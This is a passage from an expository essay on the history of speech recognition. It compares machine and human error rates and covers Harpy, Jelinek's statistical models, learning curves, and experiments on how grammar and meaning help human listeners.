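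Harpy then recognized speech by finding the path through the network that best matched the sound. It used beam search, dropping any path whose score fell more than a fixed amount behind the best one. Most paths dropped out quickly when the sound was clear, but when it was unclear, the scores stayed close together, so many paths survived and the search slowed down. Harpy usually compared only about 3% of the nodes with the sound.

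According to Reddy, Harpy made semantic errors on 5% of sentences, half the permitted rate, and had a word error rate of 3%. It needed about a tenth of the computing the target allowed. Harpy was the only one of the project's systems to meet the target, according to KubeDojo.

The figures for Hearsay-II vary. Reddy gives a semantic error rate of 16% with the grammar Harpy used and 26% with a more complex one, on about 100 sentences from the training data. Erman and colleagues give 9%, on sentences the system had never encountered. That would put the system just inside the limit. The test had only 23 sentences, though, so 9% means two mistakes, and a third would have raised the rate to 13%.

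### What each side could infer from Harpy

Harpy was hard to reconcile with the view that recognition requires something like human reasoning. It compared sounds with a fixed network and did not reason about documents or authors during recognition. Yet it was more accurate than Hearsay-II with the same grammar, and between 2 and 20 times as fast. Since the two systems shared so much, the most likely explanation is that Harpy's simpler search let it keep more alternatives open for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right sentence early.

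Pierce's supporters could answer that Harpy succeeded because its developers had done the understanding for it. They knew what users would ask about a collection of abstracts and built that knowledge into the grammar. Reddy himself called the project one of the few cases in artificial intelligence where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

They could also point out that Harpy had not attempted what Pierce said was impossible. It could recognize only the sentences in its network, which excluded ordinary remarks outside the grammar. The network also grew quickly as the vocabulary expanded and the grammar became more complex. Reddy acknowledged that the existing design would not extend easily beyond 10,000 words, although he thought better use of computer memory could overcome this. The designers of Hearsay-II had wanted a system that could cope when people broke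 the rules of the expected language, but the test used only permitted sentences and so did not measure that ability.

The project therefore showed that a machine could use knowledge of a subject without anything like thought, if the subject was small enough for engineers to write the knowledge down. It left open whether any method could do the same for conversation, where people can talk about anything.

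### Levinson's critique

By the early 1990s, recognisers based on hidden Markov models had improved enough for some researchers to speak of a "paradigm shift". Levinson (1995) objected in *Speech Recognition Technology*. He had chaired a discussion of the subject at a colloquium on communicating with machines by voice and asked how the best laboratory systems compared with people. Both speakers and much of the audience replied that machines made only about ten times as many errors. They expected systems that matched people to look much like the existing ones. Fortner later used the same ratio as evidence that the field was dead.

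Levinson thought the machines were much further behind. The comparison relied on tasks such as spoken questions about air travel, which researchers had designed around what their systems could already do. He doubted that machines matched people even on these tasks, and thought it would mean little if they did.

Levinson compared the field to astronomy before Newton. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict their positions well by adding epicycles, small circles on top of larger ones. Their predictions were at first better than those of the correct theory, but these astronomers could not explain what moved the planets. Once Newton had described the forces, the positions could be derived from them. Levinson argued that transcription was like predicting positions and that meaning was like force. If a machine could work out the meaning of a message, the words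 would "fall out" as a by-product.

This reverses the approach of the ARPA project. Levinson complained that existing work on speech understanding used meaning to improve the transcript, when it should have made meaning the main goal. The obvious difficulty with his proposal is that a machine has to get the meaning from the sound, usually by recognizing the words. Levinson also had no equivalent of Newton's equations, from which others could calculate orbits, and he said himself that the necessary science was missing.

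Levinson warned about gradual progress by borrowing the "first-step fallacy" from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Someone who climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, but progress stops at the top. On this view, falling error rates are weak evidence that a method can reach the human level, because they would also fall with a method that can't. Levinson admitted that steady improvement might work after all. He predicted that progress would be painfully slow at first, but that a real change in the underlying science would eventually make human-level recognition possible, and that it would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years (about 2035 to 2045).

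### The call for cognition-derived systems

A milder version of the view appeared a year before Fortner's essay, in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2009). They proposed six research programmes of three to five years each. One, "cognition-derived speech and language systems", would study how people learn and adapt when they listen, with help from brain imaging, and build the same abilities into machines. They particularly wanted machines that could learn from a single example, as people can with a new word or an unfamiliar accent. Another programme would have compared machines with children under ten on listening comprehension.

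*Updated MINDS Report on Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 2* (2009), by the same seven researchers, describes recognisers as extremely poor at adapting to foreign accents. The researchers expected improvement "only after we have sufficient understanding of human speech processing mechanisms". They also wrote that the use of grammar and meaning in recognition was "still in its infancy", and suggested that databases of word meanings might help distinguish phrases that sound alike.

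"Understanding" has a different meaning here. Pierce thought the machine had to understand the conversation, while Baker and colleagues thought scientists had to understand the listener. Scientific American's *Speech Recognition by Computer* similarly suggests in its subheading that large improvements may have to wait for a better understanding of human speech patterns. Either claim could be true without the other. Engineers might copy the way people adapt to an accent without building a machine that grasps what anyone means, or build a machine that uses meaning well without knowing how the brain does it.

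Baker and colleagues also discussed the error that Fortner would complain about, in which a machine replaces an unfamiliar word, such as a foreign name, with a common one. Their remedy was to run a second analysis that identified only the speech sounds, without using knowledge of which words were likely, and to compare the two results. A large disagreement would suggest that the speaker had said something unfamiliar. More knowledge of what people usually say would not fix this error, and could make it worse.

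They also did not think progress had to wait for discoveries about the brain. In the same article they wrote that the simplest and best way to improve existing recognisers on a task was to train them on more speech of the relevant kind, and that doing so consistently improved performance.

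## The view that the models and the data were the limit

Baker and colleagues reported that training on more speech of the right kind consistently lowers error rates. If so, machines may have lagged behind people for reasons that had little to do with understanding. Several researchers held this view but disagreed about what those reasons were.

### Jelinek's statistical programme

The most influential was Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who took a summer job at IBM in 1972 and ended up running its new speech recognition group. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that IBM feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. Somebody suggested speech recognition as a way to use the extra power. Only four people in the group knew anything about speech, and IBM lent the group three linguists.

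The IBM group treated recognition as a standard problem in information theory. A speaker's words enter a "noisy channel" and come out as sound, and the recogniser has to find the words that most probably went in. It does this by multiplying the probabilities from an acoustic model and a language model. The group coined both terms, as well as "perplexity". They estimated the probabilities from recordings and text, while most of the ARPA teams relied on stored templates and handwritten rules.

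IBM's first task used an artificial grammar that produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The grammar fixed the probability of every sentence, so the group didn't need a theory of English. Around 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. People read them aloud with a pause after each word, and the acoustic model was trained separately for each reader. The group now needed a way to assign a probability to any English sentence. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists, told his colleagues not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, and the group used trigrams instead.

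At first, the group smoothed its trigram counts by mixing three estimates:

P(word | previous two words) = λ₃ × f(word | previous two words) + λ₂ × f(word | previous word) + λ₁ × f(word)

Each f is a frequency counted in the text. The three weights are never negative and add up to 1. If "the amended invoice" never appears, "invoice" still gets some probability from its appearances after "amended", or from its overall frequency.

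N-gram models looked absurd as a theory of language. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore says that when he heard Jelinek explain n-grams in 1984, he was so used to formal grammars that he felt sure the approach could not be useful. Huang and colleagues write that linguists knew such models could not represent any natural language. Huang and colleagues respond that an n-gram model is an approximation, and that using one does not require believing that people produce sentences that way.

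Counting might also do better than rules for practical reasons. A grammar divides sentences into possible and impossible ones, but a recogniser usually has to choose between several possible ones, so it needs an estimate of how likely each one is. People also break the rules constantly in conversation, and counts can allow for this if the training text contains the same kind of language.

Jelinek writes that he and his group were "sure" a grammatical approach would beat trigrams, and they kept looking for one. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not help. Other methods helped a little, but not enough to justify the complication. The group still wanted grammar in the system, but they wanted a program to learn it from examples. In 1987 IBM paid Lancaster University for a treebank, a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. The group preferred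 a large collection to an accurate one, and wanted ordinary native speakers rather than linguists to mark the sentences, because they believed the speakers' mistakes would cancel out.

### The remark about firing linguists

Jelinek is best known for joking that his recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. In *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, Cox (2010) traces the joke to a 1988 talk about how to evaluate the quality of a grammar. According to an online article about Jelinek, he remembered saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" at a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, that December. The published proceedings do not include the remark, so its exact wording depends on people's memories. The speech researcher Roger Moore remembered a harsher version, in which the group fired "a phonetician/linguist".

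In Jelinek's own version of the joke, nobody is fired, and in his history of the group he says only that the three linguists returned to their old department. The subject of the talk suggests he meant that a grammar was good if it made the recogniser more accurate, regardless of how correct an expert judged its rules to be. The joke is weak evidence against linguistics because the group was improving many other things as people came and went.

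IBM's results showed that counting could replace handwritten rules for recognizing office letters read aloud with pauses, but not that it could replace all the knowledge a listener uses to follow a conversation between friends.

### Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan on local optima

By the 1990s the statistical design was standard, and some researchers thought the field could no longer see past it. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that insisting on lower error rates often suppressed innovation. Hervé Bourlard developed the argument in a 1996 article with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan, and the last two restated it later. Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, write the error rate as a function of the system's design:

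error = F(P)

P stands for all the settings a designer can change. Engineers usually make a small change and keep it if the error rate falls, which is like walking downhill in fog. They will reach the lowest point if the landscape has only one valley, but if it has several, they may stop in a shallow one and never find a deeper one, because every small step from the bottom leads upwards.

Suppose a laboratory has spent ten years tuning a system to an error rate of 20%. A student builds a different kind of recogniser and gets its error rate down to 26% in six months, but it would reach 15% with ten years of similar work. Anyone who compares the two current error rates will keep the old system. Bourlard said that almost any sufficiently new approach would at first do worse than established ones that had been tuned for years. In one of his examples of eventual success, the error rate first rose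 to 130%.

Hermansky and Morgan thought the field's publishing habits made this worse. The hypothesis in a typical paper was that the system would improve. As reviewers and editors, they rarely saw a submission reporting that it had not, and they suspected authors were censoring themselves. They also complained that systems had become collections of parts, each added because it had reduced errors at the time, and that these parts often interfered with each other.

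The acoustic side in particular had changed little. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues observed in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* (2005) that recognisers had described each frame of sound in essentially the same way for decades. One alternative used neural networks to score the sounds. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues applied these networks to broadcast news in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate* and tested how network size and the amount of training speech interacted.

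In a published reply to the 1996 article, Jelinek agreed that engineers should use what is known about hearing and speech production. He remarked that aeroplanes have wings even though they do not flap them.

Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory also published a comment, and set out his position at length the following year in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997). He compared machines and people on material ranging from single digits to telephone conversation, and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors. The digits are especially useful because neither can use grammar or meaning to guess the next one. The best machine got 0.72% of digit strings wrong, compared with 0.009% for people. The listeners had some advantages, since they earned bonuses for accuracy and could replay the recordings, but even with an artificially degraded version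 they got only about 0.1% wrong.

Lippmann found a similar gap with spelled letters. People got 1.6% of them wrong, whether the letters spelled a real word or nonsense, while a machine got 5% wrong on an easier task in which speakers said the letters one at a time. He concluded that researchers could narrow the gap by improving how machines analysed the sounds themselves. This added to Bourlard's argument by identifying the part of the system that most needed a new idea. The letter results do not show how much the same improvement would help with conversation, where people speak less clearly and may rely more on context.

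A weakness of the argument about local optima is that bad ideas also raise the error rate, so a high error rate cannot show that an idea deserves another ten years of work. Bourlard also suggested too early that the field had reached a local optimum, since the lowest error rates on Switchboard fell by more than half between 1995 and 2002 in systems that still used hidden Markov models. Even so, a better design could have existed all along, and laboratories could have abandoned it too soon.

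### Wegmann and Gillick's artificial speech

Two researchers at Nuance, Steven Wegmann and Larry Gillick, tried to measure how much the hidden Markov model was hurting speech recognition. The model assumes that, given the speaker's state, each frame of sound is independent of the others. Researchers knew this was false, because neighbouring frames overlap and a speaker who pronounces the start of a vowel oddly will probably pronounce the rest oddly too.

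The assumption makes the recogniser overconfident. Suppose a frame is twice as probable under "bet" as under "bit". Ten nearly identical frames provide hardly any more evidence than one, but the model doubles the odds for each one, giving 1,024 to 1.

Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, tested the effect with newspaper sentences read aloud. They deliberately used a simple recogniser, with a bigram language model and an acoustic model with 1,500 distinct states, each with one average sound and a bell curve of variation around it. Its error rate on the real recordings was about 18%.

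They then replaced the recordings with artificial speech that fit the model's assumptions. For each test sentence, they worked out the sequence of states and used the model to generate random frames from those states. The error rate fell to 0.2%, or 16 wrong words. They then made the artificial frames fit the model's bell curves less closely. Allowing the 39 numbers in a frame to vary together raised the error rate to 0.3%, and making extreme values more common raised it to 0.4%, so the shape of the curves was not the main problem.

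Next, the researchers sorted the frames of real recordings into 1,500 "urns", one for each state. To build a sentence, they went through its states in order and drew a frame at random from the matching urn. Neighbouring frames therefore usually came from different moments and often from different people. The error rate was still only 0.5%.

In the main experiment, Wegmann and Gillick restored some of the missing structure. They divided each sentence into stretches in which the state stayed the same, averaging 3.4 frames each, and changed the frames within each stretch.

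| Frames in each stretch | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| All drawn at random | 0.6% |
| One drawn at random, then repeated | 4.4% |
| The first from the original recording, the rest drawn at random | 5.7% |
| The first from the original recording, then one random frame repeated | 9.4% |
| All from the original recording | 17.7% |

Repeating a frame makes the frames within a stretch completely dependent on each other, and this alone raised the error rate from 0.6% to 4.4%. Restoring the original first frames raised it even more, although they made up less than a third of the total. These frames came from one person saying one sentence, so they varied together from one stretch to the next. In the original speech, replacing every later frame in a stretch with a copy of the first raised the error rate only from 17.7% to 23.8%. The later frames contained little new information, although the model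 treated each one as new evidence.

Wegmann and Gillick offered this as an alternative to the view that machines fell short because they could not reject implausible sentences as people do. They agreed that language models were "downright primitive". But they used the same crude bigram model throughout, and it was good enough for near-perfect accuracy when the sound fitted the acoustic model's assumptions.

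The experiment has limits. Mixing frames from different speakers may have made the task too easy. When the researchers drew each sentence's frames from a single speaker, the error rate rose from 0.6% to 2.0%, although they had so few frames per speaker that some dependence probably remained. They also used read sentences, and suspected that dependence was more complicated in conversation. Much of the original 18% error rate on the real recordings came from using such a simple system, because a larger recogniser that still assumed independence brought it below 6%. The researchers thought dependence explained the roughly 5% that remained.

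The result has a more serious weakness as evidence against Pierce. The researchers needed the correct transcript to know which urn to draw from. If someone mumbled the "t" in "cat", the procedure replaced the mumble with pieces of other people's "t"s, most of them clearer. It therefore removed bad pronunciation along with the dependence between frames. A better acoustic model might recover a mumbled word from the original recording, but if the recording lacks the necessary information, only context could help. Wegmann and Gillick left open which kinds of dependence a model could reliably capture.

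A mistake they made along the way also gives Bourlard's argument some experimental support. Since the acoustic model is overconfident, engineers give the language model extra weight by raising its probability to a power, κ:

score = P(sound | words) × P(words)^κ

A laboratory that replaces one part of a tuned system with a better one can easily get worse results. Wegmann and Gillick had routinely set κ to 16 for newspaper sentences. For artificial speech that fits the acoustic model exactly, the correct value is 1, but at first they left it at 16. The error rate was 2.0% instead of 0.2%, because κ was still set to compensate for the old model's faults. Further training at the wrong setting lowered the error rate to 0.7%, but when they then used the retrained model with the correct setting, the error rate rose to 8.9%.

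### How error falls as data grows

A third explanation is that the methods were adequate but the machines had too little training data. Researchers often describe the effect of data with a learning curve of this form:

E(n) = E_min + A × n^(−a)

E(n) is the error rate after training on n hours of speech. E_min is the error rate that would remain however much data the system had, for example because of faults in the model or words that are inaudible in the recording. The other term is the reducible error, which more data can remove. A sets its size, and a sets how quickly it shrinks.

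Halving the reducible error takes k times as much data, where k^(−a) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/a). If a is 0.3, k is 2^3.33, or about 10. Halving the reducible error again takes another tenfold increase, to a hundred times the original data.

Suppose E_min is 4% and a system trained on 200 hours has an error rate of 20%, so the reducible part is 16 percentage points. The error rate would be about 12% with 2,000 hours, 8% with 20,000 hours, and 6% with 200,000 hours. If a laboratory adds 200 hours every year, the first addition lowers the error rate by 3 points, but the tenth lowers it by only about 0.2 points. On a chart of error rate by year, progress appears to have stopped, although the system is still following the same curve. An improvement of 0.2 points is also easy to miss when the mix of calls in a test changes, as it did in 2002.

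Slow improvement from more data can be hard to distinguish from a real limit. In the EARS programme, training one IBM system on about six times as much speech lowered its error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%. These figures fit the formula with a at 0.3 and E_min at about 20%, which would mean the system was already near its limit and the laboratory needed a better model. They fit equally well with a at about 0.1 and E_min at 4%. In that case more data would work in principle, but halving the reducible error would take roughly 900 times as much, which nobody in 2004 could have collected.

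### Moore's comparison with a human lifetime

Roger Moore (2003) had already estimated how much speech a machine would need to match a person, in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. He used published results on broadcast news, in which a system's error rate fell from 33.3% with one hour of transcribed training speech to 20.7% with 33 hours, 19.1% with 67 hours and 18.0% with 123 hours.

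Moore plotted the error rate against the logarithm of the training hours and drew a straight line. Unlike the formula above, this assumes that every tenfold increase in data removes the same number of percentage points, so the error rate eventually reaches zero. Between 33 and 123 hours, the error rate falls by about 4.7 points for each tenfold increase. At that slope, it would fall from 18.0% to zero at about 800,000 hours. Moore estimated 600,000 to 800,000 hours from this set of experiments and 3 to 10 million hours from an earlier set.

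He then estimated how much speech people hear. One study suggested that people direct about 20 minutes of speech at a baby each day. For adults he assumed two hours of conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day, or about 2,000 hours a year. By his estimates, a two-year-old has heard roughly 1,000 hours of speech, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an 80-year-old 150,000. The machine would therefore need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that collecting more data would not be enough and researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour.

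The number of lifetimes depends heavily on the target. The usual estimate of the human error rate for conversation was 4%, which the line through the same three results reaches at about 110,000 hours, less than one lifetime. The estimates also extend results from fewer than 150 hours of speech to hundreds of thousands or millions, and no straight line can hold forever, because it would eventually predict an error rate below zero. OpenAI later used 680,000 hours for Whisper, which is within Moore's lower range, so an amount that sounded fantastic in 2003 became practical.

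The amount of text used to train the language model mattered as well as the hours of speech. In one set of experiments Moore used, the system trained on transcripts that another recogniser had produced. Increasing the speech from 4 to 135 hours lowered its error rate from 37.3% to 23.4%. With the same 135 hours but only 1.8 million words of text instead of more than a billion, the error rate was 37.4%, about the same as with 4 hours of speech and the full text.

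Moore's comparison with a ten-year-old is more convincing because it requires a much shorter extrapolation. He estimated that a machine trained on 10,000 hours of speech would get between 10% and 20% of words wrong, while a child who has heard that much speech recognizes it well. People evidently learned more from each hour of speech than the machines of 2003 did. But, as Moore pointed out, a child hears speech while watching the events that go with it. The child's advantage could come from a better way of learning sounds, or from knowing what people are talking about.

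## How much of human accuracy comes from grammar and meaning

Pierce believed that people supply much of what they hear from memory. Psychologists have measured this by playing speech with noise added or pieces missing and counting the words listeners get right. Their results help explain why machines made more errors than people. If people do no better than machines when they have no grammar or meaning to go on, their advantage must come from what they know. If they still do much better, machines are also worse at working out words from the sound alone.

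### Words alone and in sentences

In 1951 the psychologists George Miller, George Heise and William Lichten played words to listeners through noise, both alone and in sentences. *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition* (Boothroyd and Nittrouer, 1988) reports that at some noise levels people recognized up to 30 percentage points more words when they heard them in sentences. Researchers measure the strength of speech relative to noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and each increase of 10 decibels makes the speech ten times as powerful relative to the noise. A word on its own had to be about 6 decibels stronger, or four times as powerful, to be understood as often as the same word in a sentence.

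Knowing the possible answers also helped. After a correction for lucky guesses, listeners who knew each word was one of two possibilities could recognize half the words at −14 decibels. With 256 possibilities, they needed −4 decibels, or speech ten times as powerful. In the textbook *Language and Communication*, Miller (1951) wrote that scores under identical acoustic conditions could range from 5% to 95%, depending on the test material.

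In 1963, Miller and Stephen Isard tried to separate the effects of grammar and meaning by comparing how well listeners heard normal sentences, grammatical sentences that made no sense, and words in scrambled order. Listeners did best with the normal sentences and worst with the scrambled words. Boothroyd and Nittrouer later made the same comparison with 40 students, who wrote down four-word strings they heard through noise. The strings included the normal sentence "Most birds can fly", the grammatical but meaningless "Ducks eat old tape", and the scrambled "Girls white car blink".

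| Signal-to-noise ratio | Words recognized in scrambled strings | In grammatical but meaningless sentences | In normal sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 decibels | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| −6 decibels | 35% | 47% | 70% |
| −3 decibels | 49% | 56% | 84% |
| 0 decibels | 69% | 80% | 94% |

At 0 decibels, listeners missed 31% of the words in scrambled strings and only 6% in normal sentences. They got 23% of the scrambled strings completely right, compared with 85% of the normal sentences. Meaning helped more than grammar at every noise level. Its effect may be even larger than measured, because the grammatical sentences that were meant to be meaningless still made some sense. Boothroyd and Nittrouer acknowledge that "Ducks eat old tape," for example, has some meaning because ducks do eat.

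Grammar can affect how accurately people hear speech even when every sentence makes sense. In *Listening and clarity of syntactic structure*, Valian (1980) asked people to repeat grammatical sentences heard through noise. Half of the sentences had a clearer structure than their matching versions, often because of a single function word. Listeners repeated the clearer versions correctly 19% more often.

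### A formula for the effect of context

Context effects measured at different noise levels are hard to compare. Someone who recognizes 95% of words without context can gain at most 5 percentage points from it, however useful it is. Boothroyd and Nittrouer therefore used a formula that treats context as extra evidence about the sound.

The idea resembles a rule that Harvey Fletcher of Bell Labs had found for nonsense syllables. Listeners get a speech sound wrong only if they miss it in both the low and the high frequencies, and the two misses are independent, so their probabilities multiply. *From Lord Rayleigh to Shannon* (Allen, 2004), a set of slides on human speech recognition, gives an example with 100 speech sounds. Listeners get 10 wrong when they hear only the low frequencies, 20 wrong when they hear only the high ones, and about 2 wrong when they hear both, because 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

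Boothroyd and Nittrouer assumed that context works like another independent source:

1 − p_context = (1 − p_alone) × (1 − p_extra)

Here p_alone is the probability of recognizing a word without context, p_context is the probability with it, and p_extra is the probability of getting the word from context alone. Noise also makes the surrounding words harder to hear, so they assumed that the logarithm of (1 − p_extra) is proportional to the logarithm of (1 − p_alone). The equation then simplifies to:

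p_context = 1 − (1 − p_alone)^k

Context does not help if k is 1, and if k is 2 it helps as much as a second, independent chance to hear the word. Suppose a listener recognizes 70% of words without context, and k is 2.7. The chance of an error falls from 0.3 to 0.3^2.7, or about 0.04, so the listener recognizes about 96% of them in context.

The values of k they found were:

| What the listener gains | k | If 70% were right before, the share right now |
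|---|---|---|
| Real words instead of nonsense syllables (scored by speech sound) | 1.32 | 80% |
| Grammar | 1.38 | 81% |
| Meaning, when the grammar is already there | 1.97 | 91% |
| Grammar and meaning together | 2.72 | 96% |

The value for grammar and meaning together is the product of their separate values, as the formula requires. The formula also fits the results well at different noise levels. From the scores for scrambled words, it predicts scores for normal sentences of 40% at −9 decibels (37% measured), 69% at −6 (70% measured), 84% at −3 (84% measured) and 96% at 0 (94% measured).

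These values apply to short sentences of one-syllable words and to young adults who know the language well. In follow-up work, the researchers found a lower k for meaning in young children, presumably because children know less about the world. They also left out scores below 5% or above 95% when they estimated k, so the formula is untested for clear speech in a quiet room, where it probably fails. If a listener misses 2% of unrelated words, the formula predicts an error rate of about 0.002% in sentences, but people transcribing clear newspaper sentences get close to 1% wrong. Many of those errors come from lapses of attention, which context cannot prevent.

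Boothroyd and Nittrouer's k measures how much listeners benefit when the surrounding words make a word more predictable. They did not propose a theory of how listeners use context. N-gram models also use predictability, so a large k is not evidence that machines need understanding.

### Missing sounds and short excerpts

People can hear speech sounds that are missing from a recording. In 1970 the psychologist Richard Warren took a recorded sentence and replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough. Nineteen of the 20 listeners said that no speech sound was missing. Miller's textbook describes an earlier experiment in which researchers cut off the beginnings of nonsense syllables. When listeners heard only the second half of the first consonant, they identified it about half as often as when they heard all of it. In complete sentences, the whole consonant could be missing without affecting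 their answers.

Warren's result shows that people may not notice when they fill in a sound, which makes them poor judges of how much they rely on context. It is weaker evidence that they need to follow the meaning, because only one common English word fits "legi-latures" and a dictionary would be enough to restore the "s".

Conversation provides better evidence for Pierce. In 1963 Irwin Pollack and J. M. Pickett reported an experiment with secret recordings of four student employees talking about college life in a quiet room. They cut out fluent two-second excerpts of 4 to 15 words, such as "second or third but then I'd like to teach". Listeners heard the first word of an excerpt, then the first two words, and so on to the end. The recordings were clear, but Lippmann gives error rates of roughly 45% for 0.3 seconds of speech (a word or so), 15% for one second and 5% for two.

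Part of the improvement must have come from the sound itself. Listeners can learn more about the speaker's voice and speed from a longer excerpt, as well as about the topic. People pronounce neighbouring words together, so some of the evidence for a word may be in the next one, and cutting the next word off can leave a confusing sound at the end of the excerpt. The listeners also heard the first words again each time the excerpt got longer.

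Lippmann describes a Japanese experiment in which four people identified unrelated syllables in noise. Their error rate was about 24% when one person spoke all the syllables and 30% when the speaker changed with every syllable. After a change of speaker, listeners needed only three syllables to recover. The syllables formed no sentences, so the benefit of hearing the same speaker didn't come from grammar or meaning.

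### What people hear without grammar or meaning

Besides digits and spelled letters, Lippmann cited tests with nonsense syllables as evidence that people hear well without much context. At Bell Labs in the 1920s, trained listeners in a quiet room got only 2.0% of these syllables wrong, although each had three sounds to identify. A later experiment with a smaller set of sounds had an error rate of 1.5%.

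People also did well with words that made no sense together. In a 1981 experiment, speakers read sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", with the main words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Three listeners, who heard each sentence twice, got 2.0% of these words wrong. Lippmann compared this with the 17% error rate of a recogniser that treated every word as equally likely on Resource Management, which has a vocabulary of similar size. The comparison is rough because the recordings were different, but only the machine had a list of permitted words.

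Trained people can read speech without hearing it by looking at a spectrogram, a picture of its energy at each frequency over time. Six readers used spectrograms to identify letters spelled aloud. Their average error rate was 9%, and the best reader's was 5%. About two-thirds of the letter strings spelled nonsense.

Lippmann's comparisons covered six collections of recordings. Allen later put the results into one table, from which some of the figures below come.

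| Material | Machine errors | Human errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80 |
| Spelled letters | 5% | 1.6% | 3 |
| Resource Management, no grammar (people heard nonsense sentences) | 17% | 2% | 8.5 |
| Resource Management, with grammar | 3.6% | 0.1% | 36 |
| Newspaper sentences in quiet | 7.2% | 0.9% | 8 |
| Newspaper sentences in car noise | 12.8% | 1.1% | 12 |
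| Business news, close microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% | 16 |
| Business news, cheap desk microphone | 23.9% | 0.8% | 30 |
| Switchboard conversations | 43% | 4% | 11 |
| Keywords missed in Switchboard | 31.1% | 7.4% | 4 |

The two Resource Management rows complicate Lippmann's conclusion because they suggest that people also use context better than the machine does. Adding a grammar cut the machine's errors to about a fifth, while people made about a twentieth as many errors on real sentences as on nonsense sentences. But the human error rate on real sentences, 0.1%, comes from one listener, who missed three of 2,561 words, and the nonsense sentences used different words and speakers.

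Some of the other human scores are flattering. For business news, Lippmann used the majority vote of three listeners, who averaged 1.9% errors individually and 0.5% as a group. *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition*, by Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues, reports that people in these tests could replay the sentences as often as they liked, and that the researchers corrected some of the listeners' spelling. But nobody had trained the listeners or rewarded them for accuracy, and a large share of their mistakes came from inattention. Even without the spelling corrections, people made about a tenth as many errors as the best machine.

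Context stops helping when the right words and the misheard ones are both grammatical and make sense, so the listener has to rely on the sound. Among the remaining mistakes, one group of listeners wrote "the indexes averaged" for "the index has averaged", and another wrote "we could learn a lot" for "you could learn a lot". Most of the misheard words differed from the right ones by only one or two speech sounds.

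Some mistakes in these experiments have little to do with hearing. In *The Intelligibility of Non-Vocoded and Vocoded Semantically Anomalous Sentences* (1985), Mack and Gold tested 28 people on meaningless sentences, some processed by a vocoder, a device that compresses speech. People understood the sentences well without noise. Across all conditions, about 60% of the errors involved speech sounds, such as writing "symbol" for "thimble". The rest mostly involved grammar or meaning, such as "third" for "first" or "cautious" for "careful". Someone who writes "cautious" has probably heard "careful" correctly and then misremembered it. Normal sentences are easier to remember than nonsense, so experiments that compare the two may exaggerate how much context helps people hear.

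### Noise

Allen went further than Lippmann and argued that listeners identify speech sounds first and use context only afterwards, so their resistance to noise does not come from meaning at all. The evidence includes tests with spoken digits, where grammar and meaning are little help. In one that Lippmann describes, people got less than 1% of digits wrong both in quiet and at 0 decibels. The machines' error rate rose from about 2% in quiet to 40% at 0 decibels with the best method for adapting to noise, and to almost 100% without one.

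The sound of speech also contains much more information than listeners need. According to Miller, people could identify 67% of nonsense syllables using only the frequencies above 1,900 hertz, or only those below. Conversation is perfectly intelligible when listeners can identify that share of nonsense syllables. When an experimenter switched the sound on and off ten times a second, so that half of it was missing, listeners still recognized nearly all the one-syllable words. With only a quarter of the sound left, they recognized about 65%. At least for carefully spoken words, these results are hard to reconcile with Pierce's claim that the sound contains too little information.

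But the digits also had context, because the listeners knew that every word would be a digit. Wilson and McArdle (2007), in *Recognition performance on single-speaker recordings of W-22, NU6, and PB-50*, mixed nine digits at random among hundreds of other words. Their 24 listeners recognized only 48% of the digits at −2 decibels and 79% at 3 decibels, and the digits were only slightly easier than other one-syllable words. The noise and the speaker differed from those in the earlier tests, but the results suggest that much of people's success with digits in noise comes from knowing which words are possible.

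The machines in the digit tests were also given the list, so people's advantage over them must have come from better hearing. Allen's broader claim is too strong, because meaning helps people recognize words in noise. The students in Boothroyd and Nittrouer's experiment missed far fewer words in normal sentences than in meaningless ones at every noise level.

Lippmann's review also describes a study that roughly parallels Pierce's example of the fluent foreigner on a noisy train. Native speakers got 2.6% of the words wrong in newspaper sentences read aloud in a quiet room, Dutch listeners got 7.4% wrong, and three recognisers averaged 12.6% on the same sentences. Like Pierce's example, the study cannot separate the effect of knowing English from the effect of practice at hearing it.

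### Lee and Chen's test

Machines depended on context too. In 2013 the linguist Mark Liberman described an experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and his student I-Fan Chen in *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Lee and Chen tested a recogniser on newspaper sentences with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They changed the language model but kept the acoustic model the same.

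| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram (two preceding words) | 58 | 5.1% |
| Bigram (one preceding word) | 110 | 7.4% |
| Word frequencies only | 742 | 32.8% |
| None (all words equally likely) | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Without a language model, the machine got more than two-thirds of the words wrong in carefully read speech. Liberman contrasted this with a 1978 study by George Doddington and Barbara Hydrick, which used single words from a vocabulary of more than 26,000. The error rate was 2.3% after the researchers discarded 4% of the recordings as mispronounced. It is unclear from the study's abstract whether people or a machine recognized the words, but Liberman took the result to be human, and a machine probably could not have achieved it in 1978.

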